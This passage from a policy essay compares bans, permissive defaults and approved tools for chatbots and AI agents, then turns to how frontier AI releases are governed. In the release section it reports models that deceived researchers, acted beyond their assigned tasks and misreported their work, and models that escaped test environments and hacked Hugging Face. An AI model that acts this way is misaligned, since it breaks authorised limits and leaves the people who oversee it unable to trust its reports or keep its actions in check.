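| No agents | Nothing, unless she secretly connects her own | She does all the work |

Asking for approval is now the usual safeguard. Meta says that Muse always asks before it buys something or sends an email. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's agents for organisations ask by default before making changes, but whoever builds the agent can alter this. The protection depends on how carefully people read the requests. If the clerk's agent produces 60 letters a day, checking each one for 30 seconds takes her half an hour. She may soon spend five seconds on each, and would then probably miss a wrong date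 or an unfamiliar address.

Restricting what an agent can reach is therefore more dependable than asking for approval, because it still works when the clerk is tired. Scalable Capital, a German bank, used both methods when it opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. According to Hong, the assistants could analyse customers' holdings and place trades, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A customer could still approve a bad trade, but an attacker who took over the assistant could not empty the account. The design is sensible, but the bank has published no comparison of losses with and without the limits.

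Limited access also gives people a reason to use agents openly. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and get its user's permission. If an institution refuses every agent, users have no reason to adopt such a standard, and agents that don't identify themselves are harder to detect. Standard Chartered, which also blocks outside agents, is looking for safe ways to let them make transactions for organisations, and DBS is studying lower-risk transactions for its customers.

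Most employers and schools should therefore forbid staff to connect personal agents to work accounts and enforce this in their own mail and records systems. They should also supply an approved agent that can at first read only a few things and change nothing, then widen its access one task at a time as they learn from the logs. For payments, prescriptions and live computer systems, a ban on agents acting alone is worth the lost convenience, because a single wrong action can do serious harm before anyone notices. A small school that has nobody to set and check the permissions is also better off with a ban, because a badly configured agent can do as much damage as an unapproved one.

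## When does a ban, a permissive default or an approved tool work better?

A ban works best where an institution can see or physically prevent use and people can manage without the tool. An approved tool works better where neither is true, as long as it replaces most of the risky use. A permissive default suits work in which mistakes are small and someone can catch them in the finished product.

Much of the advice published for employers holds that bans backfire because people will use the tool anyway and hide it, and hidden use is more dangerous than open use. An approved tool, on this view, brings the use into the open. Each of these claims is partly true, but how far it holds depends on the tool and the institution.

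### Do people use the tool anyway?

Nick van der Meulen, of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, said in MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about 'bring your own AI'* that employees who lose access "won't just stop using generative AI" and will turn to personal devices and hidden tools. He and his colleague Barbara Wixom advise firms to write specific guidance, train staff and approve certain tools.

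The advice in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* draws on research with more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organisations between late 2023 and August 2024. Executives know what their firms have bought and forbidden, but they can't easily know how many employees ignore the rules. Member organisations fund the research centre behind this work, which lists them beside the abstract of Wixom's *Bring Your Own AI*. They include consultancies such as PwC, which earn money helping firms adopt AI, but also JPMorgan Chase, which restricted ChatGPT before building its own chatbot.

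Surveys of employees support the claim that many people keep using AI tools despite rules against it. PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for handling IT failures, surveyed 1,250 people in non-technical jobs at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Two-thirds had used AI tools against company policy, and 72% thought they knew better than their company's AI team how to use AI in their jobs, so many probably see the rules as mistaken. But the two-thirds include anyone who broke the policy even once, and the survey doesn't show how many people the rules stopped. Among Danish workers, adoption under a ban was about a third of the usual rate.

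Firms also seem able to keep out products that staff can do without. Netskope found that the average organisation was blocking ten AI apps. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope, which sells blocking software, calls blocking very effective. Its figures count apps rather than users, and most people need only one or two chatbots. Blocking a little-known app is much easier than blocking every chatbot.

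### Does a ban hide use?

In Canadian HR Reporter's *Should Canadian employers ban BYOAI?*, Van der Meulen says a ban can "drive it underground" and leave an employer with no idea of the risks. The evidence for this is fairly good. In the experiment with online workers, telling people not to use AI reduced admitted use much more than detected use. Udinmwen reports that some of the office workers PagerDuty surveyed used personal devices to hide what they were doing.

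Allowing AI doesn't stop people from hiding their use of it, though. Most AI users in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing their use, although few organisations had bans. One software professional interviewed by Cha and colleagues kept descriptions of AI use vague because more detail might have led the employer to restrict it.

The wording of a rule may matter as much as how strict it is. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified nine rules that recur in university policies and interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about them. A rule that treats it as academic dishonesty to pass off AI text as one's own can lead students to hide their use because they fear scrutiny. A rule that holds students accountable for inaccurate or biased work can encourage them to be open about it. The researchers relied on people's accounts of how they react and did not measure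 disclosure, but the interviews suggest that an institution can reduce hiding by changing what it punishes while keeping some restrictions.

A ban also can't hide use that the institution couldn't see in the first place. Even without a ban, the Victorian child protection department knew very little about its staff's use of ChatGPT until it checked its logs.

### Is hidden use more dangerous?

DNV, a risk management company that sells cybersecurity services, argues in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* that saying no to generative AI may be the most dangerous choice a security chief can make. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work, also argues that blocking it adds risk because employees may switch to tools that nobody has checked. The study did not measure that risk, and it found little difference in use across types of company policy.

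Secrecy probably makes each use of a chatbot more dangerous, because someone hiding it can't ask a colleague to check its answers. But much of the danger comes from using a personal account, whether or not the manager knows, and IBM's figures on breach costs don't settle whether secrecy adds to it.

A ban may reduce total harm even if hidden use is more dangerous. If the ban halves use, the institution ends up worse off only if the remaining use is, on average, more than twice as harmful as use was before, and nobody has measured that ratio.

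### Does an approved tool bring use into view?

An employer can see what people do with an approved tool but not what they do with other tools, and most employees with a company AI tool told Gartner that they also used personal ones.

DigiWorld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports Netskope data showing a large shift in Europe towards managed accounts. The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, while the share on accounts their organisation managed rose from 28% to 72%. But the share using both rose from 7% to 15%. This means that among people still on personal accounts, the proportion who also had a managed one rose from about 9% to 35%, and lack of access can't explain why these people keep a personal account.

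The econometrics trials in Chile provide some randomised evidence on whether an approved tool displaces others. Gallegos found that emails with study advice raised the share of students using the course assistant from 49% to about 60%. About 95% of students used other AI tools for studying whether or not they received the emails. The survey counted any use at all, so it could have missed a drop in how often students used the other tools. The course assistant did not track individual use, so the university learned nothing about what students typed into it.

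An employer can learn more by asking people what they need. Zoetis, an animal health company, runs an internal "app store" where employees apply for AI licences. They must explain why they want a tool and later describe how they used it, according to PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work*. This also shows the company which licences are being wasted.

### The case for a ban

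A ban can be worth having even if some people ignore it. Speed limits, for example, make most people drive more slowly, though some drivers ignore them. Many of the AI bans that critics call failures may have been badly communicated. Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for unapproved AI use, while only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved. A ban that staff understand and managers enforce could work much better.

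An institution can also lift a ban later, but it can't take back a patient's record or a trade secret once someone has sent it to an outside company. This favours a temporary ban while the institution checks a new product, like the one Walmart placed on ChatGPT. The drawback is that some people form habits with consumer tools in the meantime.

Approved tools also tend to increase use, which matters if the harm comes from the chatbot's answers. A company login doesn't prevent a chatbot from leaving an allergy out of a clinical note. Suppose 57 people use a chatbot under a ban and 83 use one when their employer supplies it. If both groups use it equally often and make mistakes at the same rate, the number of mistakes rises by 46%. Training would have to cut the error rate by nearly a third to offset the increase.

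The case for a ban is strongest when the aim is to protect a skill, because a pupil can avoid learning to write with an approved chatbot as easily as with any other. Norway introduced a near-ban on AI for pupils aged 6 to 13 at the start of the 2026 school year. Pupils aged 14 to 16 can use AI cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and those aged 17 to 19 should learn to use it appropriately, according to AACRAO, an American association of college registrars. The rules loosen as pupils acquire basic skills and come closer to needing AI for work.

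The main drawback of a ban is losing the work the tool would have done, and that loss grows as the models improve. Some software professionals whom Cha and colleagues interviewed also said they would not work for a company without generative AI. A ban should therefore have an end date, or at least a date when the institution has to justify it again.

### A simple model of exposure

When the worry is about confidential data, an institution can compare responses with a short formula:

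exposure = people using the tool × share of their use through personal accounts × share of that use involving sensitive data × harm per case

A ban is meant to reduce the number of people using the tool. An approved tool reduces the share of use through personal accounts, but it may attract more users. Rules about what people can enter reduce the share of use that involves sensitive data.

Suppose that 57 of a firm's 100 employees use a chatbot under a ban, all through personal accounts, and that 83 would use one if the firm supplied an approved tool instead. If sensitive data make up the same share of personal use in both cases and each leak does the same harm, exposure is 57 units under the ban. With the approved tool, it is 83 multiplied by the share of use that still goes through personal accounts. The approved tool therefore lowers exposure only if that share is below 57 ÷ 83, or about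 69%.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate, because they come from different groups. The 57 is calculated from what Norwegian men and women in the student survey by Carvajal and colleagues intended to do under a ban, for a group that is 55% male, like the sample. The 83 is the percentage of Danish workers who had used a chatbot where their employer encouraged it, though some of those employers did not supply one. Combining these groups makes use under a ban, at 57%, oddly higher than the 41% that Humlum and Vestergaard found among Danish workers whose employers took no initiative.

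Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Use under a ban | Use with an approved tool | The approved tool is better if personal accounts carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 57 | 83 | Under 69% of use |
| The ban works as well as Danish workers reported | 16 | 83 | Under 19% |
| People with an approved tool use AI 50% more each | 57 | 125 | Under 46% |
| The approved tool halves the sensitive share of personal use | 57 | 83 | Any share |

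Akamai reports that about 47% of conversations overall, and 61% of those with ChatGPT, were on personal identities. Both figures are below the 69% in the basic example and far above the 19% in the Danish one. They are averages across many firms, including some with no approved tool, so an employer would need its own figures.

The basic example also treats all users alike, which probably makes the ban look better than it is. Akamai reports that the average user had 36 AI conversations while the top 5% had at least 144 each, so the top 5% accounted for at least a fifth of the total. Heavy users have the most to lose from a ban and are probably the most likely to ignore it. If so, a ban that stops half the users could stop much less than half the use.

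If the harm per case is the same under both responses, it doesn't affect which one causes less total harm, but it still determines how much an institution should spend on reducing exposure. Even if a sales pitch and a psychiatric report are equally likely to leak, the psychiatric report justifies stronger precautions.

### Which conditions favour each response

To enforce a ban, someone must be able to see the tool or block its use. A teacher can see a phone, and a bank can refuse an AI agent's login, but an employer can't see a chatbot on an employee's own phone. When a ban is hard to enforce, it depends on people's willingness to obey, and they are more likely to obey if they have another way to do the job.

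A permissive default is easiest to defend when the harm falls mainly on adults who have chosen the risk. This may help explain why universities rarely ban AI, though they can also rely on supervised exams. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 higher-education policy documents. Of these, 24 allowed AI within limits, 14 left the decision to individual staff or programmes, and only four prohibited it by default.

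The same approach is much riskier with other people's data. *Chat First, Worry Later* found that people's use of ChatGPT varied with their privacy concerns and skill only where their employer had no policy. An employer with no rules therefore relies on each employee's judgement, while its customers or patients bear much of the risk.

It also matters whether the institution can undo the harm. A clerk can correct a bad draft, but an army can't take back a unit's location once an enemy has it. An approved tool with a company contract can protect data, but it protects people's skills only if the tool or the teacher makes them do the thinking themselves.

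The table applies these conditions to the main cases. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence, since no study has tested the alternatives against each other.

| Case | Can the institution see or prevent use? | Is there a good substitute? | Main harm | Response that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in lessons | Yes, with a pouch or locker | Most lessons don't need phones | Lost attention, which pupils can recover | Ban for the school day |
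| Chatbots for young children | At school, but not at home | Teachers and books | Skills they fail to learn | Ban at school |
| Chatbots for older pupils and students | Only during supervised work | Tutors that give hints | Skills they fail to learn | Guided tool and supervised exams |
| Office chatbots | Mostly on work devices | Usually a company chatbot | Leaked data and unnoticed errors | Approved tool and limits on consumer ones |
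| Clinicians' messages and notes | Only partly | A secure app, if colleagues use it | Leaked records and harm to patients | Approved tool |
| Clinicians' general medical questions | Hardly at all | Textbooks and colleagues | Wrong answers, which a doctor can check | Permissive default without patient details |
| Soldiers' phones on operations | Yes, if someone searches bags | Only if the army supplies equipment | Deaths | Ban, with military equipment supplied |
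| Military paperwork | On official networks | GenAI.mil | Leaked data and unnoticed errors | Approved tool |
| Personal agents on work accounts | Yes, in the mail and records systems | An approved agent with limited access | Actions that may be impossible to reverse | Ban on connecting them, plus the approved agent |

The same approach suits military paperwork and office work, even though the Pentagon can punish people far more severely than most firms can, because the power to punish matters less when nobody can see people breaking the rule. Armies and hospitals can also need both a ban and an approved tool, as Russia found when its soldiers used personal phones to fly drones.

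### The missing trial

No published trial compares a ban, a permissive default and an approved tool in the same kind of workplace or school. Comparing institutions that chose different responses is a poor substitute, because their reasons for choosing were often related to the outcomes being compared. Samsung, for example, banned chatbots after a leak, and more productive Danish firms were more likely to encourage them. If banks with bans had more leaks than marketing agencies without bans, the type of work might explain the whole difference.

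Several experiments have tested parts of the problem. The Turkish maths trial, which covered about fifty classes according to PsyPost, a psychology news site, had three groups but measured learning, and because the researchers supplied both chatbots, it couldn't show whether pupils would break a rule. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI in supervised computer-lab sessions. Two proctors in each lab recorded any use that broke the rules, and students later reported their own use. This measures obedience well, but few offices supervise people so closely.

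Carvajal and colleagues thought that randomising such policies in real institutions would not be feasible, because few would agree to take part and a study would probably need many. The problem is smaller if one large employer varies the policy between its offices. Suppose a government agency has 90 similar local offices with 60 staff each, and plans to introduce a chatbot in stages. It could assign 30 offices at random to each response:

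- The ban offices get a clear rule and a block on the network, with exceptions for disabled staff who need AI.
- The permissive offices may use any consumer chatbot but can't enter confidential information.
- The approved-tool offices get a company chatbot and training, with the same rule on confidential information if they use a consumer one.

The agency should randomise offices instead of individuals because colleagues share advice. In Chile, 35% of the students who were not meant to receive the study advice reported seeing it anyway. The agency could use two months of records from before the change to check whether the offices were alike at the start, then run the trial for six months.

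Network logs would miss use on personal phones, so the agency could estimate hidden use with a list question, which doesn't require anyone to admit to it. Half the staff in each group would see four harmless habits, such as eating lunch at their desk, and say how many applied to them without saying which. The other half would see the same four plus "used a personal chatbot for work this month". If the averages were 1.8 and 2.2, the difference of 0.4 would mean that about 40% of staff had used one.

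This method needs a lot of people. With 900 answers to each list in every group, the estimate would typically be accurate to about nine percentage points either way, or somewhat less accurate if people in the same office behave alike. It could therefore detect a large change in personal use but not a small one. Reviewers who don't know which offices the work came from could also check a sample of the work for errors and record how long it took.

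The permissive offices raise the hardest ethical problem, so the trial should use work that involves little personal information. A hospital could leave out the permissive group and compare a ban with an approved tool. Serious leaks would still be too rare to count reliably in a six-month trial. The agency could estimate the harm per case from incident reports that many employers have pooled, and measure the other three parts of the exposure formula in the trial.

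## What does this imply for governing the spread of frontier AI?

An institution's own rules do little to prevent the gravest harms of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because the people who cause them may have no connection with the institution. A hospital can ban chatbots from its wards and still have its records stolen by an outsider who used one to break in. Preventing such a theft depends more on what AI companies release and what governments let them offer. Companies and governments have less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

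| Who decides | What they can do | What stays out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Hold a model back, release it in stages, vet users, close accounts | Rival makers' models and copies people have already downloaded |
| The state | Fine the supplier, require checks on users, restrict sales | Users who disguise their location, and downloaded copies |
| The using institution | Ban a tool, allow it or supply its own | Everyone outside, and its own people's phones at home |

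Schools, firms and hospitals have mostly acted in the last of these roles, often because people already had the product. When a supplier changes the product, as Strava did with its map, the effect reaches much further.

### What makers can do before release

In a staged release, the maker gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. With vetted access, it limits certain abilities to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI used both for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and slowed the release for more testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is OpenAI's term for a model that may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

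OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, but that only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic similarly limits its Claude Mythos models to selected companies, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. Apple is one of those companies, according to MacRumors (2026).

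Vetted access partly restores the order of adoption that Karpathy thought chatbots had reversed, since large organisations again get the best technology first. It also creates an early stage in which the maker can still easily change or withdraw the product. Collingridge's dilemma includes such a stage, but schools did not experience it.

An approved route also works much like a sanctioned alternative. Someone who tests a hospital's defences for a living has a good reason to ask for things that a public chatbot refuses. Without an approved route, that person can turn to an open-weight model, which keeps no record and refuses little. The route has to be open to small organisations as well as to companies like Apple, because a rural hospital has as much to fear from an attack and far fewer engineers.

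In autumn 2026 both companies also withheld models from everyone. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers for signs of dangerous use. The pause is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, although some news reports treated the two as one.

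OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

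Vetting users would not have solved this, because the fault could have harmed honest users too. Few employers could have found it themselves, and those that relied on the agent's own account of its work would have been especially exposed. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set it back by weeks rather than a generation of models.

Competition weakens voluntary restraint. American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to an essay by Amodei summarised in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so a company that waits six weeks gives up a good part of its lead. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But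 Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

### Harm from models nobody has released

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

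The events of the previous summer support that reply. During an internal test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. MacRumors reported that Anthropic found Claude had done something similar. Johnson writes that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments, sometimes breaking into real systems while pursuing a goal. No release decision would have protected Hugging Face, which was a bystander in this case rather than a customer.

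OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and it held back some larger training runs for longer.

A model can also affect the outside world from inside the company by helping to build its successor. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. These are medians from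 a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, a delay that the public can see may matter less than a limit on what the company does with its AI model in the meantime.

### What states can do to a supplier

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

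Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is the nearest precedent for restricting a model's market access. People could get around it, but it was more effective at changing the product, because OpenAI agreed to safeguards that no school or employer could have obtained by blocking the site on its own network. The threat of losing customers should work best on large companies that earn money in Europe. It has much less effect on a developer that gives its model away and has no European business to lose.

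Australia has gone furthest in making suppliers enforce a limit on consumer use. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. They face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. Unlike a school's phone ban, the rule therefore applies at home and at weekends, and teachers and parents don't have to enforce it.

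In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so the companies did act on the law at some scale. But the total counts accounts rather than children, and it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's count of chatbot users. It counts a child with accounts on four platforms four times, and it still includes the old account of a child who opened a new one the next day with a false birth date. Some of the accounts may also have been dormant.

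The key measure is how many children under 16 still use the platforms, and for how long. A regulator could estimate this better by surveying the same children every few months, using the kind of list question that could reveal hidden chatbot use. New Zealand might serve as a comparison group as long as it has no similar limit.

For frontier AI, the Australian rule is mainly a test of whether a supplier can tell its users apart. A company that vets people for access to a model's riskiest abilities has to do the same, and it faces the same false documents and borrowed accounts. But vetting a few thousand security professionals is easier than checking the age of a whole population. The company can also refuse anyone it is unsure about, whereas refusing everyone whose age is uncertain would lock some 17-year-olds out of a service the law lets them use.

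### How open-weight models limit both

All of these controls need an account that someone can check, watch or close, and a downloaded model has none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the maker of an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

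So the controls can work for no longer than it takes an open model to match a capability that first appeared in a closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking the best open model's score on a combined index of tests and finding how many days earlier a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

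The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The table lists the main estimates.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
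| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a closed model from February 2026.

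The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Developers can train their models towards a public test, deliberately or not. As Raschka notes, AI companies also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the real frontier than they are behind the best product on sale.

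Suppose a company finishes a model in January that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and gives it only to people who defend them. If an open-weight model matches it six months later, the defenders have until July to prepare. If the company sells its model to the public in April, it can still limit misuse until July by monitoring accounts and refusing requests. After that, keeping the model from the public would do little to stop attackers, because they could use the open one. Withholding the model may delay the open one slightly beyond six months, because developers of open models can train them partly on the answers of closed models they have access to.

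Makers of open models can delay too. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai put off publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model for cyber ability. The delay gave defenders some weeks, but Z.ai could delay the release only once. It is unclear how much the safety work achieved. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

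A government could forbid companies to publish weights. Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). One country's ban would not bind developers in other countries, and the strongest open models are Chinese. A ban would also give up substantial benefits. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open weights, which means that a hospital could run a chatbot without sending a patient's notes to anyone. Private hosting would remove one of the main reasons for forbidding personal accounts.

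### The debate over diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the best-known case that society has time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in AI models from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to be at least as careful with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put less effort into restricting models and more into resilience, which is society's ability to absorb misuse and accidents. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the email system that delivers it is a better place to stop fraud.

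Workplace chatbots fit part of this account, since large employers took months or years to supply their own. But individuals adopted them much faster, as they did again with Meta's Muse agent. This matters for outside attacks, because the attacker can be an individual while the defender is usually an institution. A hospital that takes a year to approve a tool would still be reviewing it when a criminal, who needs no approval, attacked with a version of it. Slow adoption protects the hospital from its own mistakes with AI but leaves it more exposed to other people's use of it.

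Narayanan and Kapoor rightly answer that defenders can use the same models to find flaws. A browser maker that repairs a flaw also protects millions of users at once, so not every defender has to adapt separately. How much this helps depends on whether users get the repair in time.

Others want control before release, though they disagree on how much. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company. He also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, internal training, or internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. He rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because the American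 lead is far shorter than the years he thinks are needed for safety.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that any pause could work. Enforcing one would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing, and the hard part is getting rival states to commit to an institution that could do it. This objection is strong against a worldwide pause but weaker against a rule that a few large companies must test a model before they use or sell it, because those companies are easy to find, have auditors, and have something to lose if they break the rule.

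Adam Thierer starts from the opposite position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm would follow, and that the law can deal with most problems after they appear. Mozilla's examples lend this some support. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Neither project needed approval, and a licensing office in Washington or Brussels would probably never have thought of them.

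Thierer's default needs someone to pay when things go wrong. If a chatbot gives an employer bad advice, a court can usually find the supplier. Finding someone to hold liable is much harder when an unknown attacker in another country has used a downloaded model. Amodei thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability is not enough by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Amodei's company, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is not enough, because the incentives "do not line up". A company can lose no more than it owns, even if the damage is greater.

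Some governments instead treat rapid adoption as a goal. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that whoever adopts AI at scale will win any race between the United States and China. In mid-March 2026, China had about 85,000 active copies of the OpenClaw agent and the United States had 48,900. Chinese cities also offered free computing to businesses built on it. A government that sees adoption this way will be slow to restrict a supplier, although it may still keep the tool out of its own offices, as China did.

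### Which lessons carry over

Most of the evidence on phones and chatbots concerns harm that grows with the number of users. If a firm's block halves careless use of chatbots, it roughly halves the leaks, and the firm can tolerate the people who ignore the block. Harm to outsiders can work differently, because one determined person may be enough to cause it.

If each would-be attacker with a capable model independently has a 1% chance of carrying out a serious attack, the chance of at least one serious attack from n such attackers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

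| Attackers with the model | Attacks to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | About 10% |

A control that keeps the model from 900 of the 1,000 prevents nine attacks in ten. That is an excellent result if each attack is a theft from one company. But if a single attack could shut down a country's hospitals, a 63% chance of it is still intolerable, so a control has to be nearly complete to be worth relying on. These numbers are invented, but an incomplete control that is good enough for ordinary cybercrime can still be inadequate for preventing a catastrophe.

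The lesson about substitutes also carries over only in part. Clinicians used WhatsApp to do their jobs, so a good enough secure app could win some of them back. Supplying an approved tool helps with legitimate security testers, because the maker can see what they do with it. It doesn't change a thief's choices, because a thief isn't looking for an approved tool.

The advantage of acting early carries over best to frontier AI. Model makers can hold a model back while defenders use it, much as the firms that banned a tool did while they built a replacement, but this helps only if the defenders do use it. Much of that time is now wasted after a flaw is fixed but before the fix reaches people's machines. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Software makers can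 shorten that interval by sending users each fix as soon as they publish it, and hospitals can shorten it by installing the fix that day, whatever their policy on chatbots.
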